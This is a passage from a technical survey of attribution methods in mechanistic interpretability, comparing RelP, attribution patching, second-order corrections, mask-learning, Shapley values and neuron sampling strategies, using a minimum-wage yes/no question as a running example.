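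The last row of the table is the half rule, which halves the gradient at each product. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers, x·w and x·v, that both depend on the residual stream. In the toy model, the output is 2 × 3 = 6, but multiplying each input by its gradient gives 2 × 3 for one and 3 × 2 for the other, or 12 in total. The same doubling occurs every time a path goes through a gated MLP, so a path through three of them would count eight times. In the toy model, the half rule gives 3 and 3, as integrated gradients did.

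Arora and colleagues prove that RelP with the half rule conserves the total from layer to layer when scores are measured from zero. With a contrast pair, RelP applies the values it fixed on the "raise" prompt to the differences between the prompts, so the scores need not add up to the real gap of 4.0. Even when the total is conserved from layer to layer, adding up the scores of all the components in the model would count some contributions twice. If a head contributes +0.4 through a later neuron, for example, the head and the neuron each get that +0.4.

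Holding the attention weights fixed is a larger limitation, because RelP can then trace what a head copied from a token but not why the head attended to that token. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.2 on "raise" and extracts something worth +2.0 towards Yes, so it contributes +0.4. On the other prompt, it puts a weight of 0.5 on "lower" and extracts −1.0, so it contributes −0.5. The two contributions differ by 0.9. With the weight fixed at 0.2, the change in what the head extracts explains 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6. The other 0.3 comes from the head attending more to "lower" than it did to "raise", and RelP attributes none of it to the components that caused this shift.

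This matters most for the deference pair. A sentence such as "I support a higher minimum wage" could affect the answer by adding information for heads to copy or by changing which parts of the question they attend to. RelP would miss the second effect.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with actual activation patching in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used 100 prompt pairs in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Attribution patching can therefore be close to useless for MLPs on a task where a different backward rule works very well. RelP's improvement was smaller for attention outputs, so the case for using it on heads is weaker.

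### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues ran the most detailed test of these methods on neurons, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their subject-verb agreement test has four kinds of sentence. Besides simple ones like "The parents", it includes sentences with a distracting noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" whether there is one car or several. For each kind, they built circuits from attribution scores on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs, using mean ablation.

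They first compared dividing an MLP into its 14,336 activations, which are the neurons proper, with dividing it into the 4,096 entries of the vector it adds to the residual stream. Using integrated gradients for both, they found that circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. They attribute this to the nonlinear function that the model applies to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. No such function acts on the separate entries of the output, so there is less reason for any one of them to have a distinct role.

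Then they replaced integrated gradients with RelP. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and computing the scores took one backward pass instead of ten. The number of neurons needed was now about the same as the number of sparse features, which an auxiliary network learns as a substitute for neurons. In earlier work on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's performance on this kind of task, while about 100 sparse features explained most of it.

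Arora and colleagues also calculated scores without contrast pairs, using only the original sentences and measuring each activation from zero. Neurons still gave smaller circuits than the other units, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. Activations also did better than output entries in two Gemma 2 models.

The neurons in the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" are relevant to choosing a singular or plural verb. The high-scoring neurons at the subject were mostly in the middle layers and tended to encode whether the noun was singular or plural. One fired on plural nouns in several languages. The high-scoring neurons at the last word before the verb were mostly in the late layers and encoded the upcoming verb's number.

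It is unknown whether 200 neurons would be enough for the minimum-wage question. Agreement depends on one property of one word, and all 300 training pairs test that property in the same way. To repeat the experiment for policy, a researcher would need hundreds of pairs, such as raising and lowering the fuel tax or the retirement age. Averaging over these pairs would reduce the estimated contributions of neurons that respond to only one topic, so the neurons shared by all the pairs might process the words "raise" and "lower" rather than anything about the policies.

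### Scores for connections

A list of neurons doesn't show how they work together, so researchers also score the connections between components, called edges. The input to each component is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so the gradient at that input can be used to score each source separately. Edge attribution patching scores an edge from a head to a later MLP by taking the inner product of the change in the head's output between the two prompts and the gradient at the MLP's input. The same two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

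For edges between neurons, Arora and colleagues use RelP in a similar way. They multiply the source neuron's activation by the gradient of the target neuron's activation with respect to it. This gives the part of the target's activation that comes from the source. They then convert it into what they call attribution flow:

flow = (part of the target's activation due to the source / target's activation) × target's score

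The neuron from the previous section has an activation of −0.8 and contributes +0.4 towards Yes. If an earlier neuron accounts for −0.2 of that activation, it supplies a quarter of it, and the flow is 0.25 × 0.4 = +0.1. The earlier neuron therefore pushes towards Yes even though its edge score is negative, and dividing by the target's activation corrects the sign.

If neuron A affects B and B affects C, the total effect of A on C includes the route through B. If the edge score from A to C showed this total, the diagram would count the same influence again on the edges from A to B and from B to C. To measure only the direct effect, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at all the MLPs between the source and the target. The gradient then flows only through the residual stream and the attention heads, with the attention weights held fixed.

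They tested the edges on the agreement task, starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and up to 500,000 possible edges per example. Keeping about 100,000 edges with the strongest direct effects preserved over 80% of the behaviour. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, though by their own counts it would be at least 20%. Total effects and integrated gradients both did worse. 100,000 edges is still far more than anyone can read, so a circuit diagram with a few dozen arrows leaves out most of the connections needed to preserve that much of the behaviour.

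The choice of method seems to matter less for larger components. Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tests for finding circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers. They measured how far the circuits' faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes. On the Llama 3.1 tasks, RelP and edge attribution patching both averaged 0.08, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking. So a study that only ranks heads may lose little by using ordinary gradients.

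### When the estimate is wrong

Zhang and Wang studied where the errors in attribution patching come from and how to correct them. A more accurate approximation adds a term for how the slope changes:

patching effect ≈ δ × M′(a) + ½ × δ² × M″(a)

For a head, M″ becomes a matrix, and calculating the extra term takes one more backward pass. In the logarithm example, the slope at 0 is 1 and the second derivative is −1, so the corrected estimate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is closer to the true value of 0.693 than the original estimate of 1, but it is now too low instead of too high.

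Splitting the change into smaller steps makes the estimate more accurate. With two steps, the first goes from 0 to 0.5 and contributes 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. At 0.5 the slope is 0.667 and the second derivative is −0.444, so the second step contributes 0.333 − 0.056 = 0.278. The total is 0.653.

| Estimate of ln 2 = 0.693 | Result | Backward passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-order (attribution patching) | 1.000 | 1 |
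| Second-order, one step | 0.500 | 2 |
| Second-order, two steps | 0.653 | 4 |
| Second-order, five steps | 0.688 | 10 |

The size of the correction relative to the original estimate gives what Zhang and Wang call a reliability score:

R = |½ × δ² × M″(a)| / |δ × M′(a)|

Despite the name, a high score means that the estimate is unreliable. In the example, R = 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, which indicates that the estimate could be off by about half. The actual error is 0.307, so the score overstates the error here but correctly identifies the estimate as unreliable.

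Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error in gradient estimates arises in the later layers, as they respond to the patch. They found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the component itself, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). When they corrected the estimates using only the neuron's own curvature, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction.

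Another of their results fits this conclusion less well. The second-order correction reduced the error by 56–67% when they patched a neuron's input, before its activation function, but by only 2–7% when they patched its output. The later layers are the same in both cases and only the activation function differs, so for neurons that function seems to matter more than the general conclusion suggests. The correction may therefore do little for studies of neuron activations, such as the one by Arora and colleagues.

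For attention heads, the gains depended heavily on the task. Zhang and Wang took the five components with the largest true effects and measured the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, naming the right person | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the right person | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
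| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a later year | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, naming the right person | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On factual recall, the error was still about half of the range after five steps. In Pythia-410M, the single-step correction made the estimates much worse because the patch changed the activations too much for the approximation to hold. Swapping "raise" for "lower" is a one-word change, like swapping two names, but nobody has measured whether the estimates for it have errors closer to 4% or 50%.

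Errors of this size can change which heads are included in a circuit. In GPT-2, one head that helps detect repeated names ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the second-order correction moved it to 12th.

The score is a useful but imprecise general warning of bad estimates. In Pythia-410M, the threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were actually that bad. Because the score already contains the second-order term, anyone who has calculated it can apply the single-step correction without extra computation. Its main practical use is therefore to decide which components need several steps or actual patching. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison, so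 it is unclear which of the two approaches is more accurate on the same heads.

### Learning which components to keep

Gradient methods estimate each component's effect near the model's normal state, but a circuit has to work when most of the model is ablated. Some newer methods optimise for this directly. They attach an adjustable mask to each component and use gradient descent to learn which components can be turned down without losing the behaviour.

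Of these methods, the one in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) performs best on current benchmarks. It gives each component a score that starts at zero. At every training step, it picks a random budget k and converts the scores into settings between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A component with a setting of 0.7 outputs 70% of its normal value plus 30% of its value from the other prompt. The method then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer as well as possible. Because k keeps changing, the method produces a single ranking that gives circuits of any size, each nested inside the next larger one like Russian dolls.

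The researchers prove that a single training step of this method gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Further training lets the scores depart from it. The researchers see this as an advantage because of a theorem showing that attribution methods that are linear and conserve the total can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to a small change. The toy product above illustrates part of the problem, since its conserved scores of 3 and 3 did not predict the effect of removing an input.

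Their method ranks first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark leaderboard, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. The score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method whose circuits exactly matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the original answer much more strongly than the full model does, probably because they leave out the components that oppose it. For the minimum-wage question, a comparable circuit would produce +13 where the full model produces +2.4.

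The researchers recognise this problem and propose a second measure, based on how often small circuits still favour the original answer. By that measure, their method is ahead of integrated gradients for some types of component and close behind it for others. They also found that the weaker gradient methods gave different results from theirs for MLP layers but not for attention heads, a pattern Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found for attribution patching.

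*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) learns a gate for each attention head that scales the head's output, and doesn't need contrast pairs. It fits the gates twice so that the model predicts a target text well, once with a slight push towards keeping heads and once with a slight push towards removing them. Heads that stay on both times help with the task, heads that stay off both times interfere with it, and heads that stay on only when the push favours keeping them are irrelevant. A policy question has no correct target text, but the model's own answer could be used instead.

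They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds on several Llama 3 models. On syntax tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads counted as helpful in at least one of the ten fits, but only 1.4% did in all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. The model apparently contains many sets of heads sufficient for the same task, so whether a given head matters depends on which others are available. A list of the heads behind an answer from a single fit may be only one of many that would work equally well.

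Another way to avoid contrast pairs is to use paraphrases. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, calculate the gradient with respect to the model's weights for 100 examples of a task, each in five wordings, and average over the wordings. They then use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to identify directions the gradients share. Heads and MLP weight matrices score highly if they account for a large part of these shared directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, the rankings of heads were about as good as those from edge attribution patching, or better.

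The method ranks whole MLP matrices and can't rank individual neurons. It also assumes that paraphrases leave the model's computation essentially unchanged. On political topics, this assumption needs checking first, because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that replacing a contested term can change a model's answer.

### From neurons to heads

RelP works well for neurons but holds attention fixed, while patching is practical for heads because there are far fewer heads than neurons. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues combined the two methods in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026) to study subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. They describe RelP as a "hypothesis generator". They use it to find candidate neurons, then intervene on those neurons to test whether they matter.

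They used 400 pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They ranked the neurons at the subject, the preposition and the last word with RelP. To find the heads, they intervened on each one at the last word in two ways. Mean ablation measured how much the model's preference for the right verb depended on the head, which they call necessity. Patching in the head's output from the other sentence measured how far that head alone could move the model towards the other verb, which they call sufficiency. One head in layer 13 stood out, with 67% necessity and 68% sufficiency.

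To connect the neurons to the head, they changed a neuron at the subject and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the change but held what the head extracted from that position at its original value. Any effect that disappeared the second time must have passed through the head. This is a form of path patching, which isolates the effect that travels along one route.

The final circuit has 18 neurons and this one head. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, the head carries this information to the last word, and eight neurons there influence the choice of verb, some of them against the correct form. Replacing the whole circuit's activations with averages reduced the preference for the right verb from 3.48 to 0.76, which makes the circuit 78% necessary. Replacing them with activations from the other sentence moved the preference to −2.29. This is 83% of the way to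 that sentence's −3.48, which is the circuit's sufficiency. All the MLPs in the relevant layers and positions, together with the head, were only 83% necessary and 88% sufficient, with about 6,000 times as many neurons. On 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, the small circuit was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient.

The researchers used RelP to find this circuit, but they also added a few candidate neurons found with another method, then removed three of the 21 candidates because those three made little difference. They focused on one head, although a second one also carries some of the information, and they say their circuit isn't the complete mechanism. Their interventions also don't explain why the head attends to the subject.

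The same procedure would suit the content pair. RelP could identify candidate neurons at "raise" and at the last position, patching could find the heads that carry information between them, and path patching could test which neurons each head connects. The result would apply only to the version of the model under study. When Yao and colleagues examined earlier training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, they found that two other heads, both in layer 15, carried the information at first. The layer-13 head replaced them later in training, while the model's accuracy on agreement hardly changed.

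## What happens when only some neurons are examined

One backward pass scores every neuron, so a researcher who only wants a ranking doesn't need to sample. A subset becomes necessary when the next step takes extra time for each neuron. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B one at a time, which took 53 to 125 seconds depending on the task. Layers in Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of neurons, so at that speed all 32 layers would take roughly 30 to 70 minutes. That is manageable for the minimum-wage question alone, but 300 pairs of policy questions would take one to two weeks.

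Analyzing connections takes far more computation, because 458,752 neurons form about 100 billion pairs. Storage can also be a problem. At four bytes per score, the 9.2 million neuron activations of a twenty-token prompt take up 37 megabytes, and those of 10,000 such prompts take up 370 gigabytes. Finally, someone has to interpret the neurons, which would take almost four years of full-time work at one minute per neuron.

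### Ways of choosing a subset

Every neuron has the same chance of being included in a random sample, so averages over many samples are correct. But a single sample can easily miss the few neurons that matter.

A quota takes the same number of neurons from each layer. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 128 random neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to find out how much of the preceding text a neuron responds to. The previous eight tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. A quota suits this question because it is about typical neurons at each depth. It would be misleading if a researcher kept the ten highest-scoring neurons in each layer and called them the circuit. In the agreement task, the high-scoring neurons at the last word were mostly in late layers, so a quota would replace some of them with early neurons that do very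 little. A chart of important neurons by layer would also be flat, because the quota takes ten from every layer.

A more basic problem with choosing the most active neurons is that the size of an activation is partly arbitrary. If we double a gated neuron's input vector v and halve its output vector u, its activation doubles and it moves up the activation ranking, but the model's output stays the same. The neuron's attribution score also stays the same, because the gradient halves when the activation doubles.

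Neurons with the highest attribution scores are more relevant to the answer, but a list of them leaves out whatever the attribution method misses. RelP, for instance, gives a score of zero to a neuron that affects the answer only by changing where a head attends. Manual selection depends on what the researcher finds meaningful, so it favours neurons that are easy to describe.

### A random sample of 1,000 neurons

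Suppose 200 of Llama's neurons matter for the minimum-wage question. Each adds 0.015 to the logit difference, for a total of +3.0, and the others add nothing. (The number 200 comes from the grammar task, and the other figures are invented.) A researcher patches 1,000 random neurons, adds up their effects, and multiplies by 458.752 to estimate the total for the whole model.

On average, the sample contains 1,000 × 200 / 458,752 = 0.44 of the neurons that matter. The chance that it contains none is

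(1 − 1,000/458,752)^200 ≈ 65%

and in that case the estimate is 0. About 28% of the time it contains exactly one, and the estimate is 0.015 × 458.752 = 6.9. Otherwise it contains two or more, and the estimate is at least 13.8. These possibilities average out to the correct 3.0, so the estimate is unbiased. But no single sample can give a result anywhere near 3.0.

| Neurons sampled | Expected number that matter | Chance of catching none | Standard deviation of the estimate |
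| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 65% | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.4 | 1.2% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 44 | practically 0 | 0.4 |

To reduce the standard deviation to 0.3, a tenth of the true value, the researcher would have to patch a third of the model.

Repeating the sample shows how unreliable it is. Of twenty samples of 1,000 neurons, we would expect about thirteen to give 0, five or six to give 6.9, and one or two to give more. Their average is about as precise as one sample of 20,000, but repetition also produces a realistic interval, which a single sample may not. If all 1,000 measured effects are zero, the usual formula for the standard error also gives zero, which suggests perfect certainty. The statistical "rule of three" is a better guide: if none of 1,000 sampled neurons matters, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 matter in the whole model. For Llama, that limit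 is almost 1,400 neurons.

A policy question may well involve many more neurons than verb agreement does, which makes sampling more reliable if they all change the total in the same direction. With 2,000 neurons adding 0.0015 each, a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them only 1.3% of the time, and the standard deviation would fall from 4.5 to 1.4. If instead 800 neurons add 0.015 each and 600 subtract 0.015 each, the total is still +3.0, but the standard deviation rises to 12. The second case seems more realistic, given how much cancellation Oskin found.

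These figures assume that the researcher patches each sampled neuron at every token position. Arora and colleagues instead counted the same neuron at different positions as separate components when they found their 200. If the researcher drew 1,000 components from the 9.2 million in a twenty-token prompt, the sample would include any of those 200 only about 2% of the time.

### A threshold, a top 1,000 and twelve exclusions

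For their grammar circuits, Arora and colleagues took the highest-scoring neurons. When they studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", this time without contrast pairs, they kept the neurons whose RelP scores were at least 0.005 times the sum of the model's five highest logits. As written, this rule keeps only positive scores, but their circuits also include neurons with negative scores, so they presumably applied it to absolute values. They reused this threshold in *ADAG*.

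This threshold would be a poor choice for a yes/no question. Suppose the five highest logits are 20.0 for Yes, 17.6 for No, and 15.0, 14.0 and 13.4 for three other tokens. They add up to 80, so a neuron needs a score of 0.4 to be included. A neuron that raises Yes by 0.3 and lowers No by 0.3 accounts for 0.6, or a quarter, of the 2.4 logit difference between them. Its effects on the sum cancel, so it scores zero and is excluded. A neuron that raises all five logits by 0.1 scores 0.5 and is included, although it has no effect on the choice between Yes and No.

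The sum is also a somewhat arbitrary basis for the threshold. Subtracting 10 from every logit would leave the model's probabilities unchanged, but it would reduce the sum from 80 to 30 and the threshold from 0.4 to 0.15. Measuring scores against the logit difference avoids both problems, though the threshold then becomes very low when the two logits are nearly equal.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold of 0.005 of the total. If all the scores were positive and added up to the total, at most 200 could pass, since 200 × 0.005 = 1. More can pass because some scores are negative and because neurons in different layers can get credit for the same contribution. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of these neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions for their diagram. Their experiments on those 23 are evidence about what those neurons do, but the diagram doesn't show what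 the other 234 do.

Keeping only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons when scoring connections, as in the grammar task, can remove an entire route between two neurons from the diagram, even if both rank near the top. The method for scoring direct connections stops the gradient at every MLP in between. If neuron A affects neuron B only through a third neuron that ranks 1,001st, the connection from A to B scores zero, and the two connections that do carry the effect are missing because the third neuron was excluded.

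Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons by hand from their case-study circuits, each from a different layer between 2 and 23. These neurons had appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. The researchers describe them as always active and therefore unlikely to be informative about a particular task.

Excluding always-active neurons by hand is reasonable for a diagram of how a model finds state capitals, but less safe for a policy question. A neuron that is always active can still be more active on "raise" than on "lower", and one with a constant activation could push the model towards Yes by a fixed amount, which is part of the answer. A contrast pair makes manual exclusions unnecessary, because only neurons whose activation changes between the prompts get a score.

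A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on whether researchers exclude neurons only from the diagram or from the experiment as well. If the excluded neurons keep running while researchers ablate everything else outside the circuit, they can contribute to the answer, and their contribution is counted as the circuit's. If researchers ablate them too, the circuit may fail because it lacks something that every task needs. Reporting faithfulness both ways would show how much the result depends on the excluded neurons.

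### How selection distorts the scores

A RelP score for a single prompt has no random error, because repeating the calculation gives the same number. Random error arises when researchers use the score to estimate something more general, such as the neuron's average effect across policy questions. Many of the top-ranked neurons then rank high partly by chance.

The effect can be large because there are so many neurons. Suppose no neuron has any general effect, and accidents of the chosen prompts produce normally distributed scores with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.002. The 200 highest of 458,752 such scores would average about 0.007 and add up to 1.4 logits. On new prompts, the same neurons' scores would add up to roughly zero, so researchers need to test a circuit on prompts they did not use to choose it.

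Selection also distorts correlations, such as the correlation between gradient scores and exact patching effects. If the relationship is linear with equal scatter throughout, and selection multiplies the standard deviation of the scores by k, then a correlation of r becomes

r′ = r k / √(1 − r² + r² k²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across all neurons. If a researcher keeps only a narrow band of high scores with a quarter of the original spread, the correlation falls to 0.46, although the scores are as accurate as before. Keeping only the strongest positive and negative scores can raise the correlation instead, because it increases the spread. If the spread doubles, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.76. A correlation from a selected subset is therefore weak evidence of how well a method works on the whole model.

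Choosing neurons by ablating them one at a time can miss redundant ones, because two neurons that can each stand in for the other both score zero. If a random sample includes only one of the two, the other still compensates when the sampled neuron is ablated, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the sampled neuron does nothing.

Statements such as "this neuron accounts for half of the attribution" also need a denominator. In an earlier example, one neuron contributed +0.4 to a logit difference of +1.5, and all MLP neurons together contributed +0.8. Suppose that this +0.8 consists of +5.0 from neurons that favour Yes and −4.2 from neurons that favour No:

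| Denominator | Amount | The neuron's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net contribution of all neurons | 0.8 | 50% |
| Logit difference | 1.5 | 27% |
| Positive contributions of neurons | 5.0 | 8% |
| Absolute contributions of neurons | 9.2 | 4% |

A neuron's share can also be measured against the total for a subset of neurons. If the researcher keeps 100 neurons whose absolute contributions add up to 2.0, the same neuron has a share of 20%. Shares of a net total can exceed 100%, since the neurons that favour Yes together contribute more than six times the net.

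### Neuron Shapley

One response to redundancy is to measure each neuron's effect in many different combinations with others. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, did this for image classifiers, using a formula from game theory for dividing a reward fairly among players. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the neurons in a set S work normally and the others are fixed at their average outputs. With n neurons in total, the Shapley value of neuron i is

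φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S that excludes i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. An equivalent procedure is to switch the neurons on one by one in a random order, record how much performance changes when neuron i comes on, and average over all orders. In the case of the two redundant neurons, whichever comes on first adds the whole effect and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half of the credit, where one-at-a-time ablation gave both zero.

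The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders and use two shortcuts. They skip the stages where so few neurons are on that the network has practically stopped working. They also treat the search for the k most important neurons as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which slot machines to try more often. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for every neuron and takes more samples only for those whose interval includes the current kth-highest value. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same procedure for networks that learn several tasks in sequence.

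On a small network with 2,976 filters (the image-model counterpart of neurons), the bandit method needed fewer than 10,000 samples for most filters, about a tenth of the roughly 100,000 the slower method needed. The two methods' values had a rank correlation of 0.988. In a larger network with 17,216 filters, removing the top 10 reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

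There are far fewer of these filters than neurons in Llama. At 10,000 samples per neuron and 0.02 seconds per run, evaluating all of Llama's neurons would take almost three years. Evaluating only 1,000 neurons that had already passed a gradient screen would take a little over two days, but it would leave out any redundant neurons that the screen missed.

The shortcut for broken networks also can't be applied directly to a language model. An image classifier with nearly everything switched off has negligible accuracy, but a language model in that state can still score Yes above No, as in the earlier example where the fully ablated model's score was +0.4. Shapley values also average over every degree of ablation, so much of the evidence comes from models too damaged to answer a policy question normally.

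### Screening every neuron and testing a few

One way to save compute is to score every neuron with gradients and then patch the highest-scoring ones exactly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) recommend this in *AtP* and call the second step verification. It corrects scores that were too high by measuring those neurons' effects, but it misses scores that were too low because those neurons are never patched.

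Kramár and colleagues found that some neurons score too low because two effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of +1.0 on the output and an effect of −0.8 through later components, for a true total of +0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and the neuron drops out of the ranking. To reduce this risk, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the scores. This disrupts the cancellation in at least some passes. The method helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts.

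They also propose a test for components the screen missed. They set aside the top-ranked components, 1,024 in their example, and patch large random subsets of the rest. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024.

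Patching random subsets of neurons is much more efficient than patching single neurons. If each neuron has a 1% chance of being included in a run, 10,000 runs test each of Llama's neurons about 100 times. With one neuron per run, the same number of runs would test only about 2% of them, once each. However, the thousands of other neurons in each subset add noise to the measurement. The method also assumes that neurons' effects roughly add up, which would not hold for two redundant neurons.

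Stratified sampling, which uses the screen to divide the neurons into two groups and samples each one, is a better way to estimate a total. Suppose the 2,000 highest-scoring neurons include 180 of the 200 that matter. A researcher patches 500 of these 2,000 at random and 500 of the remaining 456,752, then scales up each group's result separately. Usually the first group gives about 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the second gives 0. The sum is close to the true 3.0, while a simple random sample of the same size usually gave 0. But in about 2% of runs, the second sample includes one of the 20 neurons that the screen missed, which adds 13.7 to the estimate.

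Importance sampling replaces the groups with a separate selection probability for each neuron, usually based on its gradient score. Dividing a drawn neuron's measured effect by its probability gives an estimate of the total effect. For example, a neuron with a 1% chance of selection on a given draw and an effect of 0.03 gives an estimate of 3.0. If the scores are exactly proportional to the true effects, every draw gives the same estimate, so one draw is enough. But if a neuron with an effect of 0.015 has a one-in-a-million chance of selection, drawing it gives an estimate of 15,000. Every neuron therefore needs a reasonable minimum chance of selection.

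### Correcting the scores of untested neurons

Exact measurements of some neurons can also improve the scores of neurons that nobody patches. Zhang and colleagues developed Guided-AP to do this. They noticed that on a given prompt, attribution patching's errors often have the same sign for many neurons, so a small sample can reveal an error that the others share.

For each layer, Guided-AP works as follows:

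1. Score all the neurons with attribution patching, sort them by the size of their scores, and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight random neurons from each group, 64 in total, and subtract each neuron's score from its exact effect.
3. Take the median of these 64 errors and add it to the score of every neuron that remains untested.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the highest scores outside the sample and use their exact effects.

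If the median error is −0.002, for example, an untested neuron with a score of +0.010 gets a corrected score of +0.008.

On Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the researchers spent the same computing time only on verifying the highest-scoring neurons. On two larger Qwen3 models, it was 11% to 24% lower. The tasks were naming the right person, recalling facts and making verbs agree with their subjects.

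One control experiment measured selection bias directly. It applied the median error of the 256 highest-scoring neurons to the rest, instead of using a representative sample. This made the estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task. On Gemma, the error nearly doubled for two of the three tasks. Researchers are most likely to check the highest-scoring neurons, but the errors of those neurons are a poor guide to the errors of the rest.

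The improvement is small in absolute terms because attribution patching was already accurate for these neurons. Its total error on Gemma was between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total size of the true effects, far below the errors Zhang and Wang found for attention heads. Guided-AP reduced it to between 0.7% and 1.2%. Both Guided-AP and plain verification found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so a researcher who only wants a short list gains little from Guided-AP. The correction matters more for totals, because small errors add up. If every neuron in a layer scored 0.0001 too high, the combined error would add 1.4 to the estimated logit difference.

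Exact patching can also be faster than the second-order corrections from the previous section. Zhang and Wang recommend applying these corrections only to scores flagged as unreliable, a workflow they call Screen–Flag–Fix. This makes sense for about a thousand heads, but each neuron needs its own second-order calculation. When Zhang and colleagues applied the four-step correction to 256 neurons, it took about 131 seconds per layer. Exactly patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took less time on all three tasks.

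Another version of Guided-AP learns the typical error of each attention head from 50 prompts and uses it to correct average scores on new ones. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models on factual recall, but increased it by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B on naming the right person. The researchers think selection bias is the likely reason for the increase, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads scored high, and the errors there may not have been typical. Where the correction did help, they estimate that it would have to be used on about 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saved as much time as learning it took. A study of a hundred policy questions would make better use of that time by running exact checks on the highest-scoring heads.

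## Studies that match internal activity to political positions

Most research on politics inside language models starts from a political scale, whereas attribution methods start from one answer and trace it back to the components that produced it. Researchers run a model on many texts whose position on the scale they already know, record its internal activity, and look for components whose activity changes with that position. They rarely ask the model a yes/no policy question, but their studies provide much of the evidence on where a model holds information that could be relevant to answering one.

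### Fitting a probe to each head

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, set the pattern that later studies follow. They ran a model on one prompt per politician and recorded the output vector x of every attention head. For each head, they then fitted a probe that predicts the politician's left-right score:

ŷ = θ·x

where θ is a list of weights. If x had only two entries and the fitted weights were (0.5, −0.3), an output of (1.2, 0.4) would give a predicted score of 0.60 − 0.12 = +0.48. The last step is to rank the heads by how well their probes predict the scores of politicians left out of the fitting.

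In Llama 2 7B, one of the models they used, x has 128 entries. With only a few hundred politicians, an ordinary regression on that many entries could fit accidents of the sample. Kim and colleagues used ridge regression, which discourages large weights by choosing θ to minimise

Σ (y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A probe that works on new politicians shows that the head's output contains information about ideology. It does not show that this information affects an answer, and the same limit applies to the multiple-choice probes of Wong and colleagues. The words Yes and No are not used to fit θ, so the probe could be almost perfectly accurate for a head that contributes nothing to the choice between Yes and No, and inaccurate for one that contributes a lot.

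### A left-right score from votes in Congress

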